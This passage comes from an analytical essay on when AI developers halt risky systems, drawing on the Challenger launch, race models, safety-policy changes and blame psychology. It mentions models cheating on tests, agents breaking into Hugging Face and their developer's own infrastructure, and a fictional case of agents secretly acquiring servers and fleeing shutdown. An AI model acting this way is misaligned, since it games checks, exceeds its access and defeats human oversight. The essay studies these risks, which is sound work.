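The worst case is a one-day test that keeps being delayed. Each morning the developer compares $150 million with $1 billion and sensibly decides to wait. After thirty mornings it has taken on the risk of a thirty-day wait, which it would have refused at the start. It mistakenly keeps believing, after many missed deadlines, that the answer will arrive the next day. A developer can guard against this by setting a final date when it first agrees to wait, or by adopting a rule that forbids waiting.

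Thirty days without a disaster may also make people too confident that the danger is imaginary. Those days are weak evidence, because a real danger would have a 74 percent chance of causing no disaster in that time. In the example, they should lower the probability that the danger is real from 10 percent to about 7.6 percent, still well above the 2 percent threshold.

Evidence about AI systems sometimes arrives quickly enough to justify a short wait. OpenAI took four days to trace the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face to its own agents. Developers can also reduce the risk while they investigate, as OpenAI did in August by moving Astra into isolated test environments.

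Waiting is more dangerous if the system can change in the meantime. Second Thoughts gives a fictional example in which AI agents secretly acquire servers. The company's board asks its engineers to investigate for 24 hours before it will approve a complete shutdown. The agents notice that some of their servers are gone and start moving to others outside the company's control. Here the daily risk would rise with each postponement, so a calculation based on a constant 1 percent would understate the danger of waiting.

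### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger was lost after managers demanded more evidence of danger than their engineers could provide. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning, when temperatures were forecast to be below freezing. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of each booster, and the engineers feared that cold would stiffen them and let hot gas escape. They recommended waiting until the rings were at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at any previous launch.

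NASA's managers replied that the data were inconclusive. Gas had leaked past a ring on the 53°F flight, but also on one at 75°F (24°C). Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, in which one of them told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. They then overruled their engineers and recommended a launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

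Normally, a contractor had to convince NASA that its rocket was ready to fly. Lund told the presidential commission investigating the accident that Thiokol instead found itself trying to prove the rocket would fail. The engineers had good reasons to worry but had no such proof. Demanding proof of danger before stopping amounts to setting the halting threshold close to 100 percent.

The existing data were more alarming than the engineers' charts suggested, because the charts left out flights with no O-ring damage. According to the commission's 1986 report, all four launches below 65°F (18°C) had damaged the rings, compared with only three of the twenty warmer ones. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, used data available before the launch to estimate that the chance of catastrophic O-ring failure was at least 13 percent at 31°F (−1°C), but only about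 2 percent at 60°F (16°C). They already knew which part had failed, but a simple comparison of all the flights would still have strengthened the engineers' case that evening.

NASA had known about damage to the O-rings since the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains how NASA and Thiokol came to accept it. The design allowed for no damage to the rings. When engineers found some, they analysed it, decided that a safety margin remained, and flew again. Each safe return made the damage seem more ordinary, and engineers compared new damage with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. On her account, managers mostly followed NASA's procedures and did not knowingly risk the crew's lives.

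Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial accidents, objected that Vaughan put too much weight on culture and too little on power. Managers who wanted to launch had the authority to overrule engineers who did not. Allan McDonald, who ran Thiokol's booster programme and refused to sign the launch recommendation, also emphasises pressure from managers in his memoir, *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009).

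Vaughan's account explains the years before the launch better than the final evening. Thiokol's engineers had become used to some O-ring damage, but they still objected to launching in such cold, and their managers overruled them. Her account gained support after the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth in 2003, when investigators found that NASA had similarly come to tolerate foam breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank.

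Frontier developers could lower their standards in the same way. Suppose a developer finds that a model sometimes cheats on its tests, judges the cheating harmless, and releases the model. If the next model cheats slightly more, staff may compare it only with the previous one and see a small change. Comparing every new model with the original standard would make the drift easier to notice, although managers could still overrule anyone who objected.

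Engineers could learn more about the next shuttle flight from earlier flights than AI developers can learn about a new model from previous ones. Challenger's last flight was the twenty-fifth shuttle mission, and the earlier missions had used similar boosters at known temperatures. AI developers replace their models often, and a new model may be able to do harm that the old one could not. Developers also have no single measurement that tracks the danger as well as temperature tracked damage to the O-rings.

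Delay also has different effects on a rocket launch and a running AI system. A rocket stays on the ground until somebody approves the launch, so waiting for more evidence would have kept Challenger's crew safe. Holding back an unreleased model protects the public in much the same way. But a model already in use keeps running while people argue about whether to stop it, and the burden of proof tends to fall on those who want to stop it.

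## Competition: why a company expects to lose by stopping alone

A developer that halts while its rivals carry on may permanently lose customers and researchers to them. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), industry leaders increasingly agree that AI development may soon have to slow down, and that no company can risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

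### A game with two companies

Suppose companies A and B each run a model that may be dangerous, and each must decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to halt its model. The payoffs below are invented and combine money, market position and safety in one number. A's payoff comes first.

| | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

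If B halts, A gets 4 by continuing and only 3 by halting. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and nothing by halting. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both continue and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both halted. Trusting B to halt would not change A's choice, because A gets more by continuing even when B is certain to halt.

Now suppose that a company that continues alone gets only 2, perhaps because a regulator would fine it. If A expects B to halt, A now prefers to halt too, because halting together gives it 3. Halting together becomes stable, because neither company gains by continuing alone. But continuing together is also stable, because a company that halts alone still gets nothing.

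The outcome then depends on whether each company trusts the other to halt. If A thinks B will halt with probability q, halting is worth 3q to A on average, and continuing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. A does better by halting only if q is more than one half. With the original payoffs, neither company will stop unless somebody makes continuing less attractive, but with the lower payoff, it may be enough for each company to see what the other is doing.

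Companies also face each other more than once. Even with the original payoffs, A might halt if it expected B to respond to any cheating by never halting again. Cheating would earn A 4 once and 1 in every later round, while cooperating would earn it 3 in every round. A does at least as well by cooperating if each round has at least a one in three chance of being followed by another. A company that thinks the next few months will decide the race has little reason to care about later rounds.

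### A race with one winner

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), with several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will be safe if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets something in between, and the more it dislikes losing to that rival, the less it gets.

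When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. Suppose losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster and the leader is 0.3 ahead. It chooses a safety level of 0.3, because at any higher level the runner-up could overtake it by taking fewer precautions. That leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. If the leader valued a rival's safe victory half as much as its own, it could raise its safety level to 0.6, and the chance of disaster would fall to 40 percent.

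More teams make the race more dangerous, partly because the runner-up is then likely to be closer behind. Knowledge of capabilities can also make it more dangerous, because teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, cannot tell when they need to cut corners to win. The table gives the average chance of disaster when capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and losing is as bad as a disaster.

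| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know everybody's capability |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% |

Knowledge has a larger effect when capability matters more than cutting corners. For example, if capabilities range from 0 to 2, two uninformed teams take full precautions and run no risk, while two informed teams run a risk of about 42 percent.

Information helped in the two-company game because each company needed to know whether the other had halted. The teams in the race learn something different, which is how close the others are. A developer that opens its records to prove it has stopped may also reveal how close it is.

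The model has one winner and one decisive moment, whereas AI developers share a market and often replace their systems. Its teams also cannot pause and restart, or sign an agreement. The model is more useful for studying how companies would behave if they believed the winner would take everything than for predicting the chance of a disaster.

### What lost customers do to the threshold

In the running example, the company's halting threshold is 20 percent, because a halt costs it $1 billion and its share of the harm would be $5 billion. Suppose the company also permanently loses customers to a rival during the halt, and their future business was worth $4 billion. The halt now costs the company $5 billion, as much as its share of the harm, so its threshold rises to 100 percent. Society's threshold hardly changes, because the rival gains most of what the company loses.

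If every rival halted at the same time, customers could not switch to a competitor and the company's threshold would return to 20 percent. That is still ten times society's threshold of 2 percent, so an agreement among developers would solve only part of the problem.

A rival may also cause the disaster the company is trying to prevent. If there is a 50 percent chance of this, a lone halt prevents only $25 billion of harm on average, and society's threshold for halting rises to 4 percent. The company's share of the harm prevented falls to $2.5 billion, half of what the halt costs it, so it would carry on even if it knew the danger was real.

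The $4 billion figure is invented and may be too high for a short halt, since Anthropic's revenue kept growing after it briefly withdrew two models in June 2026. A company that expects to lose customers permanently may still refuse to halt, even if that expectation is wrong.

### Promises to pause, with exceptions

Anthropic once promised to stop alone if necessary. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first versions of the company's safety framework committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

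Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. In the new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separates its own plans from the stricter measures it recommends to the whole industry, and says of those measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

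This claim is stronger than saying that a lone pause would cost Anthropic money, because it implies that the pause could leave everyone less safe. It may be true, but it is also very convenient for Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before competition forced it to choose.

Anthropic (2026) attributed the change partly to rivals, but also to slow government action and the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not call them safe, but the results did not prove them dangerous either. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic also expected that no company could meet some of the later safeguards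 alone, such as protecting a model from the most capable state hackers, though it had introduced earlier safeguards by itself in May 2025 at a reasonable cost.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

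Both promises fit the two-company game. A developer far ahead of its rivals has few customers to lose, and one whose rivals are careful doesn't fall behind by being careful too. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the most dangerous case in the race model. Anthropic also has to wait only if it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, so it may carry on when it is unsure. It softened this position in April 2026, and in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* it writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. Anthropic can therefore still pause alone, but it is no longer required to.

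OpenAI had made its safeguards depend on rivals a year earlier. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause at the time.

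If two developers both followed this clause, its conditions would keep them from repeatedly weakening their safeguards in response to each other, because neither could go below the other's level. But a careless third developer could lower the standard for both. On an invented scale of safeguards from 0 to 10, two companies at 8 could drop to 4 after a rival released a dangerous model at 3, and both would still be more protective than the rival. The test of overall risk might not stop them, because one more dangerous model adds less risk when a similar one is already available. OpenAI may drop or change the clause, since it said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

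Critics of Anthropic doubt that competition excuses its choices. In a November 2026 statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, they called it "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February policy change. Anthropic's argument about careless rivals partly answers them by explaining why a company might race while wishing that nobody did. But a company that only wanted to win would race too, so a better test is whether Anthropic accepts limits that would bind both it and its rivals.

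### Agreeing to slow down together

Developers began to ask for such limits in public in the summer of 2026. On 4 June, Anthropic proposed a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow the development of new frontier models (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control*, 2026). In late July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI research done by AI.

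The letter had 1,293 signatories by mid-September, by Perez's count, and later 1,386. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Still, most staff did not sign. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a count from the evening of 28 July, when 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of those at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. The staff totals are rough figures from LinkedIn. The request was also cautious, because the signatories wanted the ability to slow down later and did not ask any company to stop.

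On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that "we must slow the pace" so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up with what the models can do. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies and coordinating checkpoints as models became more capable. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day. Perez records only one specific commitment from them, which was Altman's commitment to accept the evaluators at OpenAI.

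Embedded evaluators would mainly help companies trust each other. If they could confirm that a rival had halted, they could raise q above one half in the version of the game where halting together is stable. They would not make continuing alone less profitable, so they would help little if the original payoffs are more realistic. In October, OpenAI accepted in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that pacing would need both collective action by developers and government measures that "shift incentives".

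The companies then had to agree on what to limit. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that Altman had described to OpenAI's staff three proposals that the industry had discussed. The article predicted that agreement among all the frontier developers would be difficult. On 22 November, Pachocki suggested a limit based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text after its first and longest stage of training. Developers would not cross a first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman then proposed shared standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, but named no outside body to check compliance.

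Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December that the companies' scores cannot be compared, because each company tests its models on its own private code. He also warned that developers limited in the first stage of training would do more reinforcement learning afterwards, which "may be a more dangerous path". OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same score on the first stage, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. A company could therefore keep to the proposed limit and still build more capable models than its competitors.

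Both companies published their scores over time during this exchange. Publishing scores could make an agreement easier to check, but it also lets each company see how close the other is, which can increase the danger in the race model. Evaluators could reduce this risk by reporting only whether a company had kept to the limit.

In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a worrying model. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that his proposals for legislation include giving evaluators the same access as employees and setting a speed limit on AI that improves itself. A law could change the incentives for every company it covered, though governments worried about China may hesitate to pass one. By early December, six months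 after Anthropic first called for a coordinated pause, the two companies were still arguing about how to measure a limit.

### Companies that held back anyway

Developers have sometimes held back without an agreement. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. It gave the model only to about fifty partner organisations, so that they could strengthen their defences. It did not release a model of the same class to the public until 9 June, when it launched Fable 5 with filters that passed risky requests to a weaker model.

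For two months, Anthropic gave up most of the sales its strongest model could have brought in. This counts against the idea that competition always forces a company to release what it has built. But holding the model back was easier than a typical halt, because nobody outside the company had come to depend on it. If Anthropic believed its model was well ahead of its rivals' at hacking, it also had less reason to fear that customers would find an equivalent elsewhere.

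OpenAI's pauses are harder to reconcile with the prisoner's dilemma. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause training. In August, OpenAI reported that it had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release, and was keeping its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again in September. Altman and Brockman later wrote that this pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", which nobody outside the company has quantified.

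One explanation is that OpenAI was itself in danger. Its agents had also broken into parts of its own research infrastructure, so the company would have borne a larger share of any further harm than the 10 percent in the running example. If it had borne 50 percent and lost no customers for good, its threshold would have been 4 percent. Pausing work inside the company also leaves existing products on sale, so customers have no immediate reason to leave. The company still loses time, which matters more the closer its rivals are.

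These cases rule out the strongest version of the argument, that no developer can ever stop alone. But all were partial halts, and none withdrew a profitable product from the public, so we can't infer from them what a developer would do if halting meant losing its customers to a rival for months.

### Should one company stop first?

Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction argue that a leading developer should shut down without waiting for an agreement. Several companies have said they might prefer to go slower but that others would race ahead. If one of them gave up a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars because it thought its product was too dangerous, its warning would be much harder to dismiss than another open letter. Governments might then act, and other companies would know that at least one rival was serious about stopping.

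In the two-company game, whether this plan works depends on the payoffs. Suppose A halts and B is sure that A will not restart. B does better by halting too if continuing alone is worth 2, since a joint halt is worth 3. If continuing alone is worth 4, B will carry on however sincere A is, unless A's halt also changes B's payoffs, for example by persuading a government to restrict everyone. If A would otherwise get 1 by racing, halting is worthwhile for A only if it has more than a one in three chance of bringing about the joint halt. A company that closed for good would never receive the 3, so it would have to close for the sake of everyone else.

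Rivals could also benefit from the closure. A less scrupulous company could tell investors that AI had become powerful enough to scare a competitor into closing, and that its own safety methods were better. It could hire the researchers who had lost their jobs. Others might say that the company quit because it was losing, or call the decision delusional. People debating the proposal have struggled to find a precedent. The closest they found was Patagonia, whose owners gave 98 percent of its shares to an environmental non-profit in 2022, but Patagonia stayed in business.

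The race model adds a less obvious objection to stopping alone: the leader's exit can raise the chance of disaster. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, all know one another's capabilities, and each considers losing as bad as a disaster. The leader is 0.3 ahead and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If the leader drops out, the new leader is only 0.1 ahead and the chance rises to 90 percent. This suggests that the company most willing to stop is not necessarily the one whose exit is safest. The race might take longer without the strongest team, but the model puts no value on the extra time.

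Anthropic objects that if a careful developer stops, it can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Supporters of a shutdown reply that plenty of research needs only existing models, and that the company could spend its remaining money on that research and on persuading others to stop. Their reply is plausible for some questions but less so for dangers that appear only in stronger models, unless rivals agree to share those models.

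A company could instead stop training stronger models and continue to sell the ones it has. It would still have revenue to pay for research, and it could restart if nobody followed, so it would give up less by pausing, but the pause would also be less convincing. Its customers would leave gradually as rivals' models improved, so governments and other developers would have some time to respond before the company had to choose between resuming training and shrinking.

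## Why a false alarm can cost a decision-maker more than a missed halt

Even if a company could halt without losing customers to a rival, whoever gave the order would still be risking their job and reputation. The harm from a halt appears on the first day, and everyone knows who ordered it, but a successful halt leaves no proof that it was needed. Second Thoughts gives the example of Covid, where a lockdown severe enough to stamp out the virus in early 2020 would have looked excessive because the pandemic that justified it would never have arrived.

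The same difficulty arose in June 2026, when the US government's order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. One of Anthropic's objections was that nobody had shown any harm. This was reasonable, since by Perez's account the government disclosed no specific national-security finding. But when a halt comes in time, there is no harm to point to, and outsiders still cannot tell whether this one prevented any.

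Records of AI accidents similarly omit any halt that prevented all harm. Perez used two language models to classify reported incidents of AI harm, and found no halt in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis. Fear of blame cannot explain every failure to halt, because in many cases nobody had the legal authority or the technical means to stop the system.

### The personal threshold

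Suppose a decision-maker cares only about avoiding blame. As before, p is the probability that the danger is real. Let F be the blame for a false alarm and M the blame for a missed halt, both measured in career damage. A missed halt brings blame only if people trace it to the decision-maker, which happens with probability t. A justified halt looks like a false alarm with probability u.

Someone who halts takes blame F if the danger was imaginary, and also if it was real but nobody recognises that. The average blame for halting is therefore

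(1 − p)F + puF.

Someone who carries on takes blame only if the danger is real and people trace the failure to them, so the average blame is ptM. Halting is the safer choice for the person when ptM is larger than the blame for halting, which is the same as

p > F / (tM + (1 − u)F).

The table uses invented values, with F = 1 and M = 10.

| Chance that people trace a missed halt to this person (t) | Chance that a justified halt looks like a false alarm (u) | Personal halting threshold |
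|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 9% |
| 10% | 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 80% | 83% |
| 5% | 80% | None: the person carries on even if the danger is certain |

In every row, a missed halt does ten times as much damage as a false alarm, yet the decision-makers in the last two rows would let a probable disaster go ahead. In the last row, a justified halt brings more blame on average (0.8) than a missed halt (0.5).

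Even the person in the top row would not halt until the chance of danger reached 9 percent, while society's threshold in the running example is 2 percent. To match society's threshold, M would have to be 49 times F, or 4,999 times F for a $5 trillion disaster, where the threshold is 0.02 percent. No employer could arrange that last ratio, because a person has only one career to lose and a $50 billion disaster would already end it.

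The formula exaggerates the reluctance to halt because most people act on conscience as well as career interest. It also treats t and u as fixed, although the decision-maker can influence both. An executive who never asks for a written risk assessment is harder to blame later, which lowers t, as does sharing the decision among several bodies. A developer can lower u by continuing to study a halted model in isolation and publishing the findings. With these figures, raising t from 10 to 50 percent cuts the threshold for halting from 83 to 19 percent, while making every justified halt recognisable cuts it only to 50 percent.

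### How people judge a decision afterwards

People often judge a decision by its outcome instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time, a tendency psychologists call outcome bias. Baron and Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 by asking 20 students to rate medical decisions. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated part of the experiment with 692 people. Participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. Some participants read that the operation succeeded and others that it failed. Both groups rated the decision to operate on a scale from −3 to 3.

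When the physician had made the decision, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, although the odds had been identical. When the patient had made it, the ratings were 1.76 and 0.90. Participants therefore judged a failed decision more harshly when someone had made it on another person's behalf, and anyone who halts a widely used AI system is also deciding for other people. The study used only one medical story, so the effect may be larger or smaller for an executive.

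Warning people about outcome bias may not help much. On average, participants thought the outcome should count, and the 44 who thought it should not still gave higher ratings after a success.

Outcome bias can also make people too harsh on a missed halt, because even weak warnings look obvious after a disaster. But disasters are rare. If a danger has a 10 percent chance of being real, carrying on turns out well at least nine times in ten, and people will usually praise the decision. A halt looks unnecessary in those nine cases, and may look just as unnecessary in the tenth, because no disaster followed.

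Election results suggest that prevention earns little credit. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, even though the paper estimated that $1 of preparedness prevented about $15 of damage. More recent research, summarised in the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, found that voters support preparedness more than legislators assume. The two findings are compatible if voters like preparedness in principle but cannot see what it prevented when they vote.

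People also tend to judge harm more severely when someone causes it by acting than when someone lets it happen, a tendency called omission bias. Spranca, Minsk and Baron published a classic demonstration in 1991, which Jamison, Yay and Feldman repeated with 313 Americans in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (2020). In one story, a tennis player knows his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the club's salad dressing. He either recommends the dressing or says nothing while the opponent orders it, and the opponent gets a stomach ache. Participants rated the recommendation as more immoral than the silence, by a little under half a standard deviation, and awarded the victim more compensation when the player had recommended the dressing. A second story, about a witness who either lies to the police or keeps quiet, gave similar results.

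Critics had argued that omission bias might be specific to vaccination decisions, or might appear only when the same people compare an action with an omission. Jamison and colleagues answered both objections by using everyday stories and showing each person only one version of each story. Contrary to the other results, however, participants thought that the characters who kept quiet would feel more regret than those who acted.

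*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis of 21 samples, found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.14 to 0.77. There were some signs that journals had favoured positive results. The effect was stronger for moral judgement and blame than for people's own decisions, so the meta-analysis is better evidence of how the public would treat someone who ordered a halt than of what that person would choose if nobody were watching.

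Halting a system already in use is an action, while letting it run looks like doing nothing, so omission bias adds to the blame for a false alarm. Before a release, the bias has the opposite effect, because releasing the model is the action. This may be one reason developers hold back new models more readily than they withdraw old ones. The comparison is loose, because the characters in these stories wanted to do harm, and an executive who leaves a model running usually does not.

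### When nearly every alarm is false

A decision to halt may begin with an alarm from an automatic monitor. Suppose an AI agent carries out a million runs and one in 10,000 is dangerous. The monitor catches 90 percent of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 1 percent of the safe ones. It then raises 90 real alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about one alarm in 112 is real. Most of the alarms are false, even though the monitor is fairly accurate, because there are so many more safe runs than dangerous ones.

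A single alarm therefore means a 0.9 percent chance of real danger, which is below society's 2 percent threshold in the running example. Halting the whole system for every alarm would be a mistake, though stopping one run to examine it may cause almost no loss. If a second, equally accurate monitor also flags the run, the probability rises to about 45 percent. That would be enough for a company with a threshold of 20 percent, but not for a person whose threshold is 50 or 83 percent. The 45 percent figure is correct only if the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if developers build them in the same way.

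Someone who investigates 100 of these alarms has a 41 percent chance of never finding a real one, and could easily conclude that the monitor is useless. In many workplaces, designers set alarms to go off at the slightest irregularity to miss as little as possible. The resulting false alarms can make operators trust the system less and respond more slowly, according to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. This is known as the cry-wolf effect.

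The same calculation applies when public health officials test people without symptoms for a rare infection. *Diagnostic tool or screening programme?*, a paper on Covid testing, warns that people asked to isolate unnecessarily may be less willing to isolate once the infection is common.

Tornado warnings offer a much larger test, because about three-quarters of those in the United States are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used casualties from 1986 to 2004 to compare areas with different false-alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 percent more people and injured 14 to 32 percent more. Around the time of the deadly 2011 season, almost 80 percent of warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false. One forecaster told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Tornado watchers are missing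 more storms, giving shorter notice*, that he had no doubt the false alarms had killed people.

Survey results are less consistent. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, questioned people within a month of a severe storm. A county's false-alarm rate predicted whether residents had taken protective action, but it did not predict how common they thought false alarms were. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern states and found that neither the false-alarm rate nor the number of warnings predicted protective action. About 30 percent of them lived in counties where every tornado warning over five years had been false. Even so, residents generally overestimated how accurate the warnings were. Trainor and colleagues also review earlier research on hurricanes and floods, most of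 which found no cry-wolf effect.

The casualty figures may partly reflect other differences between areas, and surveys depend on people accurately reporting what they did. The cry-wolf effect is probably stronger among engineers who watch an AI monitor than among households in a storm, because the engineers see the result of each investigation, while no official tells the public that a tornado warning was false. The evidence is mixed even for people who receive frequent alarms. In the driving experiments from *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings whether or not they were reliable.

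US forecasters have put more emphasis on avoiding false tornado alarms since 2012, and the false-alarm rate has fallen. But according to Lim and colleagues, forecasters now also detect a smaller share of tornadoes and give less notice. A developer that makes its monitor less sensitive faces the same trade-off, unless it also improves the monitor.

Changing what an alarm means may help more. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* reports that people lose faith fastest in warnings that sound like yes-or-no predictions and keep failing, and it recommends describing a raised level of risk instead, as fire-danger ratings do. A developer could similarly attach a modest precaution to each level of risk, so that nobody would have to claim disaster was certain before acting.

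### When blame leads to too much caution

Officials who warn the public about natural disasters can have more to fear from staying silent than from a false alarm. People may complain that officials exaggerated a storm, but a researcher quoted in WYSO's *To dodge blame officials prepare public for worst* (2011) says they are far angrier if officials tell them it is safe to stay and they then lose their homes. Similarly, later assessments judged the 1976–77 evacuation around the La Soufrière volcano justified, although no major eruption followed. The failures to warn before eruptions at Ontake in 2014 and Whakaari in 2019 drew lasting criticism.

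Ordering an evacuation can bring political trouble, and the mayor of New Orleans waited too long to order one before Hurricane Katrina. NYU Stern's *Research Highlights* describes a study of hurricane evacuations which concludes that "the costs of errors drive the action threshold". The study suggests that officials in smaller counties may copy their neighbours' decisions, partly to deflect blame if the decision proves wrong. An AI company could do the same by halting only after a competitor had.

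Economists often describe drug regulators as too cautious for the same reason. If the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a harmful drug, newspapers can name the victims. If it refuses or delays a good one, the people who die without it are hard to identify, and FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) calls them an "invisible graveyard". In the formula, refusing a drug corresponds to halting. If F is 0.1, M is 10 and the public traces every harmful approval to the regulator, the threshold is about 1 percent, so a regulator who wanted only to avoid blame would refuse almost any drug that might be dangerous.

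Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated how strict the FDA should be. Drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5 percent chance of approving a drug that does not work. Montazerhodjat and Lo weighed the harm of bad approvals against the harm of bad refusals. The best figure was 27.9 percent for pancreatic cancer, because dying patients lose little by trying an ineffective drug, and 1.2 percent for prostate cancer, which is less deadly. The usual standard is therefore much too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer. Fear of blame should have made it too strict for both, so at least part of the problem is that the FDA applies one convention to very different diseases.

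Some FDA reviewers thought the agency approved too many drugs. In a 1998 survey by the advocacy group Public Citizen, they named 27 drugs from the previous three years that they thought the agency should have refused, and only six that it had wrongly refused. But only 53 of 172 reviewers replied, and those with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

Recent events also show that refusing drugs can put a regulator's job at risk. Vinay Prasad, who oversaw vaccines and gene therapies at the FDA, briefly lost his job in July 2025 after a dispute with the drugmaker Sarepta. In March 2026 the FDA announced that he would leave again. By then, the agency had sent refusals or requests for further studies to more than half a dozen companies developing treatments for rare or hard-to-treat diseases, according to WRVO's *Trump administration's embattled FDA vaccine chief is leaving for the second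 time* (2026). A Republican senator was investigating the agency's refusals of rare-disease drugs (Axios' *The cloud over the FDA has not yet lifted*, 2026). Marty Makary, the head of the FDA, left in May after investors complained about rejected drugs, though Axios' *Makary's exit creates new uncertainty at FDA* (2026) also lists his management and a disagreement with the White House over vaping as reasons.

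One of the disputed decisions concerned a gene therapy for Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder. The FDA demanded a new trial in which some patients would undergo sham surgery. In *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, DeGette (2026) criticised the agency for contradicting its earlier guidance and said that advocates and scientists considered the trial unethical. A senior FDA official called the original study "stone cold negative". If the official was right, the FDA was being blamed for a justified refusal, and u in the formula measures that blame.

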